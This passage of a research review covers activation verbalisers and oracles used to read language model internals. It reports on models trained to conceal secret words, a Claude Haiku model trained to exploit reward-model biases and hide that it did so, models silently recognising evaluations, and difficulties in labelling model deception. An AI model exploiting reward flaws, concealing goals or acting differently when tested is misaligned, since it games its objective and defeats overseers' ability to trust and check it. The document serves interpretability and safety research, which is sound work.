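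### Whose knowledge is in the description

The verbaliser itself might have worked out the essay writer's native language. It is a copy of Qwen with extra training, which may have made it better than Qwen at drawing conclusions from traces of the text in the activations. Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that Qwen missed.

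Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this objection on earlier describers in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Given only the text, the language model Llama 3.1 correctly answered an average of 64% of questions such as which currency a country uses. A describer trained from the same model also averaged 64% when it used activations.

Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model, which answered about as well as the trained describer on most of the tasks. A describer could therefore succeed by recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also gives this problem as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

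In their third control, Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people, full of made-up countries, foods and games, and then asked describers about its activations. Describers that had not learned the biographies never gave a correct answer. The researchers then taught the biographies to the describer but not to the model it was describing. That model's activations now held no information about the biographies, but the describer still answered correctly between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses. But even a guess from the right list had to come from the describer, because the other model had never seen the list.

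The oracles from 2025 did somewhat better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues taught models the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. The oracles had not learned these biographies. For open models, training raised the oracles' accuracy from about 5% to 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

A stronger control keeps the text the same and changes the model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained with other researchers' methods to hint at a secret word without saying it. For each of four base models, one version concealed "moon", another "ship" and a third "snow". The verbalisers were trained only on the base models, and the prompts contained none of the three words. At positions where all three versions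 processed identical text, the descriptions named the correct secret 12% to 25% of the time and one of the other secrets at most 2.8% of the time.

A describer that only recovered the text, or relied on its own knowledge, would have given the same answers for all three versions, so the differences between the answers must have come from the activations. Using a verbaliser on other altered models also seems reasonable, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss in reconstruction when the alterations are small.

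### A model's reports about itself

A model can also act as its own reader. In Lindsey's concept-injection experiments, Claude Opus 4.1 missed most of the injected concepts but gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. The low false-alarm rate matters because a model that always claimed to notice something would never miss an injection. The open models that tended to guess "apple" suggest that a model can detect an injection without identifying it. Such a model might help researchers find an opaque state but be unable to tell them what it represents.

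If a model has private access to its own states, it should learn to predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and separately to predict the other model's behaviour from the same kind of data. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign of private access. Earlier studies had given mixed results. This one doesn't settle whether larger models have such access, or whether a model might have it for some states and not others.

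Patrick Butlin has asked whether language models have *higher-order representations*, which represent the system's own states instead of the outside world. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary of his argument, some initial evidence suggests that they do, but it isn't conclusive. The injection results could have a simpler explanation, at least for detection. A model could respond to any unusually strong activation by saying that it notices a thought, without representing the activation as a thought. It is harder to explain in this way how a model names the right concept.

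### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers often test describers on secrets they planted themselves, because they then know the correct answer. On one set of models that concealed a word, the 2025 oracles found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internal states.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a more elaborate secret. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases in the systems that score AI models' answers. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI investigator that could question the model and read descriptions of its activations discovered the underlying cause of this behavior without access to the training data.

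The verbaliser in that test started as a copy of the altered model, so it had the invented study in its own parameters. It might have recognised the odd behaviour and supplied the explanation itself. Torrielli and colleagues avoided this problem by using verbalisers that had never been trained on the altered models.

A system that can read secrets planted in a model may not be able to read states that arise in ordinary training. In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in models that nobody had altered for the purpose. For example, Gemma, an open model from Google, misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two quantities from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

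Claude Opus 4.8 read records of many such cases and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. It was no more accurate when it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually included both the behaviour and the feature that caused it, but they included the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed.

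Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves an obvious trace. If "moon" is active in a model whose prompt has nothing to do with the moon, an investigator can easily spot it. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something already in the prompt, so no concept stands out. However, their test was about causes, and a description can be right about what an activation contains without helping anyone predict what would change the behaviour.

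*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method also strongly affects how easily researchers can find a planted behaviour. Researchers can only plant secrets they can state, so tests that use planted secrets can't show whether a describer would recognise something people have no words for.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, a state that nobody had planted. They could not observe this belief directly, so they checked whether the descriptions changed as expected when the situation did. They sampled 50 positions from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, or 4%. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where Claude never mentioned a test in its own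 output.

The verbaliser tended to mention tests less often when the prompts were rewritten to look more realistic, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. These results fit the idea that Claude recognised the tests, but they would also appear if the verbaliser itself had learned to recognise text that looked like an exam.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers often cannot reliably label what a model believes. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples in which a model says something it believes is false. They usually check what the model says in one situation and assume it believes the same thing in another. But a prompt can change the belief, or the model may treat the prompt as a request to play a role.

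Smith and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemini models. When prompted to play a fictional character, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once it was asked to stop role-playing. But when told in its prompt that it was Qwen, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. A researcher who labelled both kinds of false answer as lies might be wrong about both, because Gemini may have been acting in the first case and mistaken in the second.

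Researchers can try to give a model a belief by training it on documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true. They must still find out whether the model believes the claim, using the same questions and observations they would use for any other belief. If they also train the model to hide the belief, its answers can no longer confirm that it has the belief. Smith and colleagues suggest choosing beliefs that affect more than what the model says about them. For example, a model might tailor its advice to a user's gender while denying that it knows the user's gender.

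Smith and colleagues take a view of belief close to Dennett's, and they accept that this view may leave a belief's exact content unsettled. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. If a model's belief were equally indefinite, a describer that mentioned the bed would be adding a detail the belief lacked, and no experiment could show that the pocket was right instead.
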